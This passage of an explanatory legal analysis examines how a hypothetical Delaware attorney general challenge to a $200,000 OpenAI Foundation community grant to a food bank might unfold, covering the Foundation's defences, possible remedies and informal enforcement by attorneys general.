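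The Foundation would first ask the judge to dismiss the case. It would argue that the purpose clause covers the "associated benefits" of AI and related economic initiatives, and that helping a community through a period of rapid change is one of these. At this stage, the judge would have to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint were true. She would dismiss the case if she took the general-benefit reading, but would probably let it continue if she took the AGI-linked reading, because the complaint describes a grant with no connection to AI.

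Each side would then have to give the other its relevant documents. The attorney general would want the food bank's application, the staff's notes and the minutes of any meeting where the board discussed the fund. The outcome would probably depend on these documents. If the notes showed that staff chose the food bank because it wanted to try forecasting demand with AI, the Foundation would have a good chance of winning. If they showed only that it was a well-run charity in a poor area, the Foundation would have to rely on the broadest reading of its purpose.

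The Foundation would have other defences:

- **The business judgment rule.** This would protect the choice of this food bank over another one, but not a grant outside the purpose.
- **Legal advice.** If the directors had reasonably relied on a lawyer who told them that the grant was within the purpose, they would be much less likely to have to repay it themselves.
- **The small amount.** *Denckla* makes no exception for small grants, though a judge might order a milder remedy.
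- **The state's earlier silence.** OpenAI had announced its community fund before Delaware issued its Statement of No Objection. That could not widen the purpose, but it would help the directors show that they had acted honestly.

Even if the attorney general won, the food bank would probably still keep its freezer. Under Delaware's General Corporation Law, a transfer is not invalid merely because the corporation lacked the power to make it. Few judges would want to take back money that the food bank had accepted in good faith and spent on feeding people.

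A court could order the directors to pay damages, but this is unlikely. Delaware law lets a corporation's certificate of incorporation protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. A director who voted for a grant after reading a legal memo warning that it was outside the foundation's purpose would be at real risk of liability, while one who made an honest mistake about an ambiguous clause probably would not.

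The most useful remedy would apply to future grants. The judge could declare what the clause requires and forbid the Foundation from making unrestricted grants without an AI-related reason. A court might remove directors in a much worse case, such as if they repeatedly diverted money to their own businesses, but one freezer would not come close to justifying removal.

It would not be sensible to bring this case over $200,000, because the lawyers could easily cost more than that. The Foundation would also pay its own lawyers with charitable money. An attorney general who cared about the issue would do better to challenge the whole community programme, which had awarded $90.5 million by October 2026.

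### What attorneys general do instead of suing

An attorney general can often change a charity's behaviour by asking questions. The office might request the grant files, point out a problem and accept a promise to handle the next round of grants differently. The charity usually has good reason to cooperate, because the office could sue it.

Delaware's review of OpenAI's restructuring was unusually large. The attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to examine the deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. She obtained her conditions without suing.

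A concern about community grants would take far less work. An official could raise it at one of the meetings that the 2025 agreements require. The Foundation might then have its lawyers review the riskier grants before the board approved them. If an official asked for more than the purpose clause requires, the Foundation could refuse, and the state would have to decide whether to sue.

This kind of enforcement is cheap and quick, but the public may never learn of it, and it produces no ruling on what the clause means. A private understanding with one attorney general also might not last, because both states elect their attorneys general and a successor could take a stricter view.
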